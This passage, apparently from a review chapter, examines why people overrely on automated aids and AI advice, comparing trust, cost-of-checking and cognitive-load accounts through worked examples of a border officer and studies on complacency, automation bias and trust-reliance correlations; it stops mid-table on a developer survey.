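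People's actual monitoring only partly fits this argument. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* measures how efficiently people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constantly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. They became more efficient with time, which is hard to reconcile with complacency. But in this model the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability gave people no reason to look less in that task.

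### A rule for when checking pays

The officer's choice about a single pair of faces can be put in the same terms. She has seen the program's answer and can either accept it or check it first. Five quantities matter:

- r is the probability that the program is right.
- L is the loss from a wrong final answer.
- c is the cost of a check, in the same units as L.
- d is the probability that a check catches an error when there is one.
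- f is the probability that a check leads her to overturn a correct answer.

If she relies on the program, she loses L whenever it is wrong. If she checks, she always loses c, and she still loses L when she misses an error or overturns a correct answer.

Expected cost of relying = L(1 − r)

Expected cost of checking = c + L[(1 − r)(1 − d) + rf]

Checking is the better choice when the second cost is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

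c < L[(1 − r)d − rf]

The term (1 − r)d is the share of cases in which a check corrects an error, and rf is the share in which it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose the program is right 92 per cent of the time and a wrong answer loses her 100 points. On a quiet morning, she catches 60 per cent of its errors and overturns 1 per cent of its correct answers, so a check saves her an average of 100 × (0.08 × 0.6 − 0.92 × 0.01), or 3.88 points. When the desk is busy and a radio is going, she catches only 40 per cent of the errors and overturns 3 per cent of the correct answers, so a check saves her an average of 0.44 points. If each check takes 2 points off her score, she should check on the quiet morning and rely on the program when the desk is busy.

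| | Value of a check | Total cost if she checks | Total cost if she relies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 3.88 | 6.12 | 8.00 |
| Busy | 0.44 | 9.56 | 8.00 |

Her belief about the program is the same in both rows, at 92 per cent. The better choice changes because she has become worse at checking. Load can also raise the cost of checking. If the queue raised c from 2 to 4 points, she should stop checking even if her skill stayed the same. In either case, a trust questionnaire could show no change while her overreliance rose from accepting 40 per cent of the program's errors to accepting all of them.

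With these figures and a check that costs 2 points, the rule implies that load should change her choice only when the program is right between about 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Below that range she should check in both conditions, and above it in neither. Checking a very accurate program can do harm even when the check costs nothing. At 99 per cent accuracy and with her quiet-morning skill, she would correct 6 wrong answers in every 1,000 answers and change almost 10 right ones to wrong.

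The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If letting an error through loses her 100 points but wrongly overturning a correct answer loses her only 20, because a colleague soon corrects it, a check under load is worth 2.65 points, and she should keep checking. Before calling someone's reliance sensible, a researcher needs to know how bad each kind of mistake is for that person.

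### Tests with a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the first direct tests of this account with AI advice. Earlier experiments had found that people accept wrong AI advice just as often with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected this was because reading those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. They predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance when they made checking much easier.

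Across five studies, 731 online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path, either drawn on the maze or written out as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could find the mistake.

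The researchers tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They called the system only "the AI", described its answers as suggestions and did not say how accurate it was. During training, but not during the test, participants learned whether their answers were right.

The estimates below compare overreliance, meaning how often people accepted wrong suggestions, between conditions. They are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. A positive number means more overreliance in the first condition named.

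| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze against easy maze, exit only | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Exit only against drawn path, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Exit only against drawn path, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Exit only against drawn path, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written path against drawn path, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written path against drawn path, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
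| Bonus of 1 cent against 50 cents per maze, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Most of the maze results fit the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A drawn path did not change overreliance in a maze that people could solve at a glance, but it reduced overreliance in a hard maze. A written path, which people had to trace move by move, was no better than no path. In a small exploratory study, the drawn path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

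Two predictions failed. The drawn path did not clearly help in the medium maze, and in the hard maze its effect did not depend on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the medium maze was not hard enough and that the hard one was too hard for differences in that enjoyment to show. Both explanations are possible, but if researchers can decide after seeing the data how hard a maze must be for the path to help, this part of the account has not been tested very severely. The second and third studies also reused participants from the first, so the results are less independent than those of five separate experiments would be.

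A harder problem is that most of the comparisons change both how well people can check and how much effort it takes. A path that turns blue at a wall lowers c, but it also raises d almost to 1, and even someone who didn't weigh effort against benefit would notice the color change. In the hard maze without a path, some people may have tried to solve it, got lost and taken the AI's exit because they had nothing better. They would have failed at checking rather than decided to save effort, but the overreliance rate counts both in the same way.

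The bonus study avoids this problem because it kept the maze the same and changed only the bonus for a correct answer, which was either 1 or 50 cents. Each of the 114 participants worked under both bonuses, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. This is the best evidence in the set that people choose how hard to check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying participants for correct answers also made them ask for AI advice less often.

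The last study measured how much people would give up for easier checking. They repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the suggested exit and earning fewer credits for one with the path shown, and the smaller amount was adjusted until they were indifferent. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits in a medium maze were worth 10 cents, but the differences were in the direction the account predicts.

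These were low-stakes puzzles with flawless explanations, and a real AI system rarely shows its mistakes as clearly as a line through a wall. More recent evidence about ordinary use comes from a survey. Du (2026), in *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention*, asked 432 students in China what they thought about verifying AI-generated material. The questions came from a theory of how people protect themselves against risks, but they match the terms of the checking rule closely:

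| Students' belief | Term in the rule | Effect on motivation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors would have serious consequences | L | 0.19 |
| They are likely to meet errors | 1 − r | 0.17 |
| Verifying finds errors | d | 0.24 |
| They are able to verify | d and f | 0.22 |
| Verifying takes time and effort | c | −0.18 |
| Not verifying is convenient | c | −0.21 |

Every effect has the sign that the rule predicts. The effects are standardised coefficients, and motivation predicted the intention to verify with a coefficient of 0.52. But the students answered all the questions in one sitting, and the survey did not observe any actual checking. It also estimated a separate effect for each belief, whereas the rule multiplies the terms. Under the rule, someone who is sure that she can't find errors should not check at all, however serious the errors would be.

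### Can people know what a check is worth?

People need values for r, d and f to apply the rule, but they often have no good way to get them. An officer can learn r only if somebody tells her when the program was wrong. Her d is even harder to learn, because she doesn't notice the errors she fails to catch.

People's first estimates of r can be too high. Dzindolet and colleagues told students that an imperfect aid would help them look for camouflaged soldiers in 200 pictures. Before using it, the students expected it to make about 14 errors (93 per cent correct), compared with about 46 from a human helper. Misjudging r by a few percentage points is enough to change the decision. If the officer believes that the program is right 98 per cent of the time when the true figure is 92, a quiet-morning check seems worth only 0.22 points to her, so she skips it and loses 1.88 points per passport on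 average.

People may also overrate or underrate how well they check. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study, the share of answers that participants said they could verify fell to 68.2 per cent for difficult problems. They expected to do worse on harder material, as the rule requires, but the figure measures their confidence, not whether their checks succeeded. Seeing the advice may itself weaken the check. The simulated people in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) are biased towards the assistant's verdict even while checking it, and their checks fail more often when the verdict is wrong. If real people do the same, an officer who measured her skill on faces without the program would overestimate d.

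Better information does not always lead to better choices. In another experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students learned after 200 pictures that the aid had done far better than they had. They then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the aid's, and 81 per cent chose their own. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* found that people's performance with an aid stayed far below the best they could have achieved, whichever format the aid used to present its judgements. The gap was larger when the aid was more reliable.

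Defenders of the account reply that people need not calculate anything. Kirlik writes that skilled operators learn to behave well by adapting to their task over a long time, and offers the model to describe where that adaptation should lead. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise suppose that people weigh costs and benefits subconsciously. A related reply treats people's limits as part of the problem they have to solve. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (Jokinen, 2021) models a driver who does the best she can while uncertain about whatever she is not looking at. Behaviour that falls short of a perfect calculation may still be the best available to a person who can look at only one place at a time.

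The second answer can explain too much, because almost any behaviour is optimal for a person with the right limits or preferences. For example, some of the coupon students said it was fairer to be paid for their own work, so a defender could count fairness as a benefit and call their choice rational. Researchers can test the account only if they measure people's limits and values separately, before looking at their choices.

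People need feedback to adapt. The helicopter pilots could see the scout stop whenever they typed without the autopilot, and the maze participants learned during training when they were wrong. The officer sees her queue grow with every check but seldom learns who was an impostor, so she can learn within a day how much time checking takes but may not learn its benefit for years. If she adapts to what she can see, she will check less than the rule recommends whenever her checks are more useful than she realizes.

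## The view that load moves people from deliberate to automatic processing

On the cost-benefit account, an officer who skips a check because the queue is long has made a choice, even if she hardly noticed making it. Many psychologists doubt that busy people choose at all. The officer may intend to compare every pair of faces and still accept a wrong answer, because she was listening to the radio when it appeared or because she looked at the photo without comparing the faces. An observer could not easily tell whether she was saving effort or had run out of attention, but a bonus for catching impostors should help in the first case and can do little in the second.

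### Deliberate and automatic thinking

According to dual-process theories, people think in two broad ways. Automatic thinking is fast and takes almost no effort, as when the officer recognises her own sister in the queue. Deliberate thinking, such as comparing a stranger's ears and jaw with a small photo, feature by feature, is slow and needs working memory, which holds the few things a person can keep in mind at once. A second task that fills working memory interferes with deliberate thinking but leaves automatic thinking mostly intact, so a busy person should fall back on habits and first impressions.

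A related theory from research on persuasion is the heuristic-systematic model. The social psychologist Shelly Chaiken proposed in 1980 that people who hear an argument may either examine the reasons (systematic processing) or apply a simple rule such as "experts are usually right" (heuristic processing). At the border desk, the rule would be "the program is usually right". Systematic processing requires both motivation and ability. The model is hard to tell apart from the cost-benefit account on motivation, since both predict that a person who cares little about being right will stop thinking early. They differ on ability, because in Chaiken's model an officer may badly want the right answer and still be unable to think it through with a radio in her ear.

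The source of a message can influence people even when they think carefully. In a 1994 experiment by Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran, students read a description of a telephone answering machine, said to come from either a respected consumer magazine or a discount store's leaflet. Students to whom the task mattered judged by the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak. When the arguments were mixed, these students still thought hard, but the source affected how they interpreted them. A blurred passport photo is also mixed evidence, and once the officer has seen the answer "same", she may attribute an odd jawline to the lighting.

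Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka applied this kind of reasoning to automated aids in the 1990s. They described automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". On their account, once the officer has the program's answer, she stops looking for other information and so doesn't weigh the answer against the faces. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines a commission error as acting on the advice without verifying it against other sources. Under this definition, a count of wrong answers is not enough to show that people made commission errors, because they may have checked the advice before acting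 on it.

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the claim in 1999 with students in a simulated flight task. Students with a very reliable but imperfect aid monitored the instruments worse than students without one. They missed events when the aid gave no prompt, and they followed wrong prompts even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. The second result is hard to explain with the cost-benefit account, because glancing at an instrument takes little effort. However, students who expected the aid to be right nearly every time may not have thought even a glance worthwhile.

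### Watching a reliable machine while doing other work

The experiments on complacency tested whether people notice when an automated monitor misses a fault. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people worked on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while a program watched for system malfunctions. The program missed some malfunctions, which people had to catch themselves. The share it caught stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

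After about 20 minutes, people with the steady program were much worse at noticing its misses than people with the changeable one. In Morrison's collection *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993), Hilburn, Molloy, Wong and Parasuraman put the overall detection rate at about 32 per cent under automation and 75 per cent when people monitored by hand.

This gap seems to arise because a program that behaves the same way for 20 minutes lets people's attention drift to the work they still have to do by hand. Load alone cannot explain it, because people who monitored by hand had the same tracking and fuel tasks and more to do in total, yet they caught more than twice as many malfunctions. Average reliability doesn't explain it well either. The changeable program alternated between the same two reliability levels that the steady programs used, so the two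 groups should have done about equally well if people had watched only according to average reliability.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught the program's misses very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether the program's reliability was constant or varied. Poor monitoring therefore depended on both competing work and constant reliability.

Four years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had looked for complacency and found little sign of it. Forty students each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the hardest task was to spot two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had an aid that announced these pairs. It announced 22 of the 24, missing one in the first half-hour and one near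 the end.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, out of 40 | 35 | 36 |
| Detected in the last half-hour, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Average time to detect the early conflict | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Average time to detect the late conflict | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The table covers only the conflicts that the aid missed, which the unaided students also faced. The aid slowed people down at first, but the gap closed, mostly because the unaided students became slower as the session went on. With 20 people in each group and two misses by the aid per person, Thackray and Touchstone could easily have overlooked a moderate difference in detection. They also told the aided students that backing up the aid was an important part of the job, and each conflict stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds. The single-task experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues is a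 cleaner comparison because it kept the same monitoring task and removed the other work.

Parasuraman and other colleagues later found the same poor monitoring in experienced pilots, so inexperience alone doesn't explain it. The program in the 1993 study failed far more often than a real autopilot does, which was another objection to the findings. Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this in 1996 by staging only one failure in a session. People with other tasks were still more likely to miss the failure than people who only had to monitor.

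### What ten minutes of manual work does

Hilburn and colleagues, in Morrison's collection, describe an attempt to bring back attention that may have drifted away from a steady program. People worked through twelve ten-minute blocks. In the control group, the program did the monitoring throughout. A second group took over the monitoring in the fifth block, and a third group did so only if they had been catching fewer than 57 per cent of the malfunctions.

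In the sixth block, when the program was again in control, the two groups caught an average of 60 per cent of the malfunctions, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the control group. The advantage shrank over the remaining blocks.

The cost-benefit account doesn't obviously predict this improvement, because ten minutes of manual work did not make the program less reliable. The account could explain the improvement if the manual block taught people how often malfunctions occur or made them quicker at spotting them. But it would also have to explain why the improvement faded, since people don't usually forget such things within an hour. Fading attention is the simpler explanation, though the experiment didn't measure attention directly.

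In another of the experiments, people performed worse the more often the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control. Their performance declined somewhat less when they controlled the switching themselves. Hilburn and colleagues based these results on preliminary analyses.

### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

Until 2010, researchers mostly studied complacency in people who watched machines and, separately, automation bias in people who took advice from them. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey considered the two together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that both come largely from where people direct their attention.

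Their model starts with a tendency to watch less closely, which they call complacency potential. A reliable and consistent aid encourages this tendency, which also depends on the person's attitude to technology. Competing tasks then turn it into behaviour, and the person looks at the raw evidence less often or takes in less of it when she does look. If the aid was right, nothing bad happens and she becomes a little more careless. If it was wrong and she finds out, she becomes more watchful for a while. If she doesn't find out, she has made an error of omission if the aid was silent, or of commission if it gave bad advice.

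The officer at the border desk will go through the first of these loops hundreds of times for each time she goes through the second. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. This makes sense if the aid was right in most of the cases they practiced on.

Parts of the model are close to the other two views. Its feedback loop, in which experience with a machine affects how closely people watch it, resembles the one in Lee and See's account of trust. A busy person who looks less often at a reliable machine may also be dividing her attention as well as possible, which was Moray and Inagaki's objection to calling such people complacent. The model describes where attention goes, but doesn't settle whether the person chose to direct it there.

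*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes how monitoring could decline without a person choosing to monitor less. Connectionist models consist of simple linked units, and experience gradually strengthens or weakens the links. This one reproduces the basic drop in monitoring, the effects of steady reliability and task complexity, and the recovery after a spell of manual control. However, these results were already known, and a model of someone who weighs the pros and cons of monitoring might reproduce them too.

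### Looking without seeing

The most distinctive claim of the attention account is that people can look at the evidence and still miss that it conflicts with the aid's advice. The officer looks at both faces, and would appear on camera to have checked them, but she doesn't notice that the noses differ and enters "same".

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported something like this in 1998. Professional pilots in a simulator received a false engine-fire message while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. Later memories are weak evidence of what someone perceived at the time, but these pilots evidently did not think they had skipped checking the other instruments.

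Manzey and colleagues later used a simulated life-support system to record which readings people called up before accepting an aid's diagnosis of a fault. Some people accepted a wrong diagnosis even after opening every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They had already done most of the work of checking, so a wish to save effort doesn't explain their mistake well. The checking rule can represent this failure as a lower *d*, the chance that a check catches an error, but it doesn't explain why *d* falls.

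Monitoring under automation remained poor even when Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the monitoring display to the centre of the screen, where people could see it without looking away from their other work.

Someone who looks at the evidence and then follows wrong advice may have missed the conflict, or may have noticed it and decided that the aid was more likely to be right than they were. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that effects researchers attribute to complacency may often come from complex reasoning under uncertainty. In their view, how a person uses the computer's help varies with the details of each case, the person's skill and the design of the aid. An officer who sees two different noses, remembers that lenses distort and accepts the aid's answer of "same" has thought about the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion. Researchers need to ask what people saw or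 measure their confidence to distinguish her from someone who never noticed the difference, and most experiments do neither.

### What studies of AI advice add

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias in AI-supported work, published between 2015 and 2025. The experiments had 19,774 participants, 9,000 of them in a single study. Romeo and Conti name trust and task complexity as the main causes of overreliance, and report that high workload, time pressure and checks that are hard to carry out make it worse. They attribute overreliance partly to limits on attention and working memory, and partly to a general tendency to save mental effort. They also allow that some overreliance may be a strategy for reducing load. They find support for all three views and do not choose among them.

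Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, who found automation bias in single-task studies as well and linked it more closely to cognitive load than to multitasking. This weakens the idea that people need several tasks at once before they stop monitoring well. A complicated enough check can fill working memory by itself. This would fit the radar experiment, in which the students watched one display and only had to compare altitudes to make the check. It also brings the load view closer to the cost-benefit view, because a check that overwhelms people also takes a lot of effort.

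Anchoring is another mechanism in the review. People who see the AI's answer before forming their own tend to end up closer to it and are more likely to agree with it when it is wrong. This can happen even to someone with plenty of time and no other tasks, so a lighter workload would not necessarily remove it.

In one experiment, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The readers could examine the images themselves, but the results don't show whether they looked less closely, missed what was there, or saw it and deferred to the system. Much of the review has the same limitation. Its 35 studies usually measured agreement with wrong recommendations, which can show when overreliance rises but is poorly suited to showing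 why.

An experiment with brain recordings comes closer to measuring the mechanism. Its 23 participants classified images with AI support, and harder decisions raised their workload and led to more overreliance. However, as with the blurred passport photos, harder images also give people a reason to follow the AI that is separate from workload.

Three studies in the review found no general automation bias. Their participants, including police officers and mental-health practitioners, mostly accepted advice that matched what they already believed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an automated cue simply replaces a person's own search for information. Romeo and Conti reply that people sometimes follow advice they think poorly of, as radiologists did in another study in the review. Both findings can be true of different people and tasks, which suggests that automated cues replace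 a person's own search only under certain conditions.

### What the three views predict

The three views overlap, but they lead to different expectations on four questions.

| Question | Trust guides reliance | People weigh the cost of checking | Load weakens deliberate thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| How closely does trust track use? | Closely, where people are free to choose and can't fully understand the aid | Loosely, because trust affects only how many errors they expect | Loosely if other tasks take their attention, more closely if trust becomes their shortcut |
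| Does load change use when trust is constant? | Only through the other influences on intention | Yes, if it changes the cost or value of a check | Yes, even when a check is still worth making |
| Do higher stakes restore checking? | Only if people feel more at risk | Yes, if checks catch enough errors | Only while people have attention to spare |
| Which remedy works? | Helping people match their trust to what the aid can do | Easier checks or larger rewards for being right | Fewer competing tasks or spells of manual work |

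The two versions of the load view answer the first question differently. If a busy person falls back on simple rules, her trust in the program may be the rule she uses, in which case it should predict her behaviour better on a busy day than on a quiet one. Lee and See describe trust as a shortcut that replaces supervision when people can't observe directly. If the radio instead draws her attention away, she will miss errors whether or not she trusts the program.

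Lee and See allow workload to affect the intention to rely, so a change in use under load while trust stays constant would not refute their account. To separate the cost-benefit view from the load view, researchers need cases where checking the automation is clearly worthwhile even for a busy person. If people stop checking in those cases, that would be evidence against the cost-benefit view.

The maze experiment with bonuses supported the cost-benefit view on stakes, but its participants had only one task. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk is not a significant influence on automation bias. In a personnel-selection experiment they describe, stressing people's responsibility for the decision did not make them verify the AI's recommendations significantly more, but telling them the AI could make mistakes did. However, stressing responsibility is a weak way to raise the stakes, and nobody in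 that experiment stood to lose very much.

The remedies can be hard to tell apart. Lee and See want people's trust to be well calibrated, meaning it matches what the automation can do, and to have good resolution, meaning it changes when that capability changes. A warning about errors could improve calibration, but it also raises the expected value of checking. Requiring people to answer before they see the advice, a form of cognitive forcing, might prevent anchoring, or it might just make them do the work they had hoped to avoid.

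A fairer test would vary stakes and load independently. Officers would earn either a small or a large bonus for correct answers, with or without a radio to monitor. The experimenter would record how often they checked and how many errors their checks caught. If load uses up attention, the large bonus should have much less effect when the radio is on. The cost-benefit view can predict the same result if the radio makes checks less effective, so the experimenter would also have to measure how effective checks are with the radio on, by making a comparable group of officers check every pair under that condition.

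## How well trust predicts what people do

If trust guides reliance, the officers who trust the passport program most should also accept its answers most often. Patton checked how far this holds by collecting published experiments that measured both trust and use of automation in the same people. She searched Google Scholar, the journal Human Factors and the proceedings of the field's annual conference for papers on trust and either dependence, compliance or reliance. She kept only studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and use by what people did, such as switching the automation on or agreeing with it. Fourteen articles met these conditions.

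### A weak correlation across people

Her table lists 25 correlations between rated trust and use, ranging from −.23 to .71 with a mean of .15 (the discussion in the same chapter gives .13). At .15, differences in trust account for about 2 per cent of the variance in use. Suppose 400 officers all disagree with the program about one passport, and 200 of them accept its answer anyway. At that correlation, about 115 of those 200 would come from the more trusting half of the officers and 85 from the less trusting half. The journal article that followed, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), concludes that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

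The extreme correlations come from very small samples. The highest, .71, comes from six people in the second of Muir and Moray's experiments with a simulated plant, and its 95 per cent interval runs from −.24 to .97. Their other experiment, also with six people, found a correlation of −.16. The lowest, −.23, comes from the 18 people in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment and has an interval from −.63 to .27. Excluding samples of fewer than 30 people narrows the range to between −.22 and .45, but the mean is still .15.

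That mean is less secure than one from 25 independent correlations would be, because several of them come from the same people. A paper by Chien and colleagues supplies five correlations and the largest samples. Weighting every correlation by its sample size gives a mean of .16, which drops to .10 without that paper. Patton also notes that one study reported a significant correlation with reliance but gave no figure for a non-significant one with compliance, which probably makes the average slightly too high.

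Sorting her table by type of behaviour shows a difference that the overall mean hides:

| What people did | Correlations | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the aid's silence or all-clear (reliance in the narrow sense) | 9 | .21 | .11 to .47 |
| Acted on its alerts (compliance) | 10 | .13 | −.22 to .45 |
| Switched the automation on | 6 | .07 | −.23 to .71 |

All nine correlations between trust and narrow reliance are positive. This may be because ignoring an alarm is risky, so even people who distrust the aid respond to it, whereas accepting its silence means doing nothing, so trust has more influence on whether they do it. The samples are too few and too uneven to establish this explanation.

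### Trust and looking at the evidence

Trust may affect how closely people watch an aid more than it affects whether they use it. Patton reports a mean correlation of −.31 between trust and visual monitoring, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. She suggests monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, although it shares only about 10 per cent of its variance with trust ratings.

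The mean of −.31 comes from three correlations in two studies, one with 35 people and one with 6. A third study, by Pak and colleagues, found the opposite. Its 45 participants could open extra information before accepting or rejecting the aid's suggestion, and those who trusted the aid more opened it more often (.35). Including this study weakens the mean to −.14. Patton excluded it because clicking on information and working through it takes much more effort than a glance. That is a fair reason to separate it from eye movements, but opening the information is also closer to deliberate checking than a glance is.

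In *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three further experiments. They found that people looked at the automation less when they trusted its performance more, but found no such link for trust in how it worked or in what its designers meant it to do. So an officer would be more likely to stop looking at the photos because the program keeps being right than because she approves of its purpose.

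In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants judged claims with an AI system's verdict, its explanation and the underlying evidence available. Those who trusted the system more used the evidence less (correlation −.29) and the explanation more (.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Trust shared only about 8 per cent of its variance with use of the evidence, so many people must have checked, or not checked, for other reasons.

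### Newer studies with AI advice

In the same experiment, the correlation between trust and following the advice was .425, much higher than Patton's average. Trust accounted for 18 per cent of the variance in agreement with the AI. Because the experiment measured agreement, part of the link may be coincidence, and people may trust the AI more because it agreed with them.

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* by recording a first answer. They gave each of 385 adults in the UK a description of a patient and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or let the illness pass. Participants then read advice from an OpenAI model and chose again. The advice differed from the first choice for 146 of them, and the researchers counted a change to the AI's answer as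 reliance.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in this piece of advice | .35 | .20 to .49 |
| Distrust of this piece of advice | −.19 | −.34 to −.02 |
| Trust in the system (the most widely used general survey) | .24 | .09 to .39 |
| General readiness to trust technology | .07 | −.10 to .23 |

The more closely a questionnaire's questions matched the decision, the better it predicted that decision. People's opinions of technology in general barely predicted whether they would take a specific piece of advice about a specific patient. Some of the low correlations in older work may therefore be due to questionnaires that were too general.

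But the correlation of .35 may overstate how well trust predicts switching. Participants filled in the questionnaire after their final choice, and someone who has just changed her mind to match the AI has a reason to say that she is comfortable with its advice. The questions also come close to measuring intention. One item reads "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and the researchers defined trust as a willingness to follow such advice. Even if the correlation is accurate, it leaves 88 per cent of the variance in switching unexplained. Among the 400 officers, it would mean that 135 of those who gave way came from the more trusting half and 65 from the less trusting half.

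Trust predicts what people intend to do better than what they do. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that a three-item trust scale predicted people's intention to rely on AI. Trust also predicted this intention in Rehman's survey.

US Army researchers found no link between trust and reliance on automation in a flight simulation (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*). Seventeen military aviators handled four tasks at once in four trials of about five minutes. Automation could take over any of the tasks, and it was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two. The aviators rated their general readiness to trust technology before the trials and their trust in this automation after each one.

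The researchers kept three kinds of behaviour apart. Delegation meant switching the automation on unprompted. Compliance, in a different sense from the one used for alarms, meant switching it on after a prompt appeared on the screen. Reliance was the share of time it stayed on. Neither trust measure predicted any of the three. The automation's actual reliability made no detectable difference to its use either, perhaps because five minutes was too short for the aviators to notice it. The kind of task mattered far more:

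| Task | Trials with delegation, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Managing fuel and other resources | 59 |
| Tracking a target | 51 |
| Communications | 25 |
| Monitoring the system | 24 |

The aviators handed over the tasks that needed constant adjustment and kept the ones that needed only an occasional response. They also followed prompts more often when they rated their workload higher.

Ranes and colleagues call the missing link a "belief-behavior gap", but their sample was too small to rule out a moderate link. With 17 people, a simple correlation must be stronger than about .48 to reach the usual threshold for significance. If the true correlation were .35, as in the health study, an experiment of this size would miss it about seven times in ten. Their statistical models used all the trials, which provided somewhat more information, but four ratings from the same aviator provide much less information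 than ratings from four aviators.

### When trust falls and use does not

In all the experiments in Patton's review that varied an aid's reliability, trust and use both rose when the aid became more reliable and fell when it became less reliable. Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised use. That ratio depends on how one matches a rating scale to a rate of use, so its exact size matters less than the finding that people adjust their opinion of an aid more readily than their behaviour towards it.

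Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, similarly concluded that when people report less trust in AI advice, their reliance often does not fall to match. The evidence is thin, because only one of the six studies they reviewed, by Klingbeil and colleagues, introduced AI errors and then measured what people did. Trust fell modestly after the errors, reliance fell less, and people kept overrelying. In another of the six, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk affected people's stated trust in the AI more than their reliance on it. The other four did not measure behaviour after an error, and some dealt only with opinions.

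A threshold like the one in Gao and Lee's model would produce this kind of lag, so the lag need not mean that trust is irrelevant. If an officer rates her own skill at 5 out of 10, her trust in the program can fall from 9 to 7 without changing what she does, but a further fall to 4 may change it completely. A study that ended when her trust was at 7 would find that trust fell and reliance stayed the same.

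Workload can also make trust and reliance diverge. Patton found only three usable studies that varied workload, and their results differed. In one, people under higher workload trusted the aid more and acted on its alerts more, but relied less on the absence of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong. In another, trust stayed the same while people looked less at the automated task. In the third, trust fell and people still looked less at the task, although the correlation between trust and monitoring would suggest that they would look more.

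### Using AI without trusting it

The most familiar evidence that people use automation they don't trust comes from surveys of programmers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its users every year. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which drew on more than 49,000 responses, reported that use of AI tools was rising while trust in their output fell. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), about 47 per cent of the respondents used AI tools daily and another 18 per cent weekly, yet 46 per cent distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33 per cent trusted it.

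If 65 per cent of respondents used AI at least weekly and 46 per cent distrusted it, at least 11 per cent must belong to both groups, because the two percentages add up to 111. This assumes that the same people answered both questions. The true share could be as high as 46 per cent.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) offered more detailed answers about trust. Of 14,304 people who answered:

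| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
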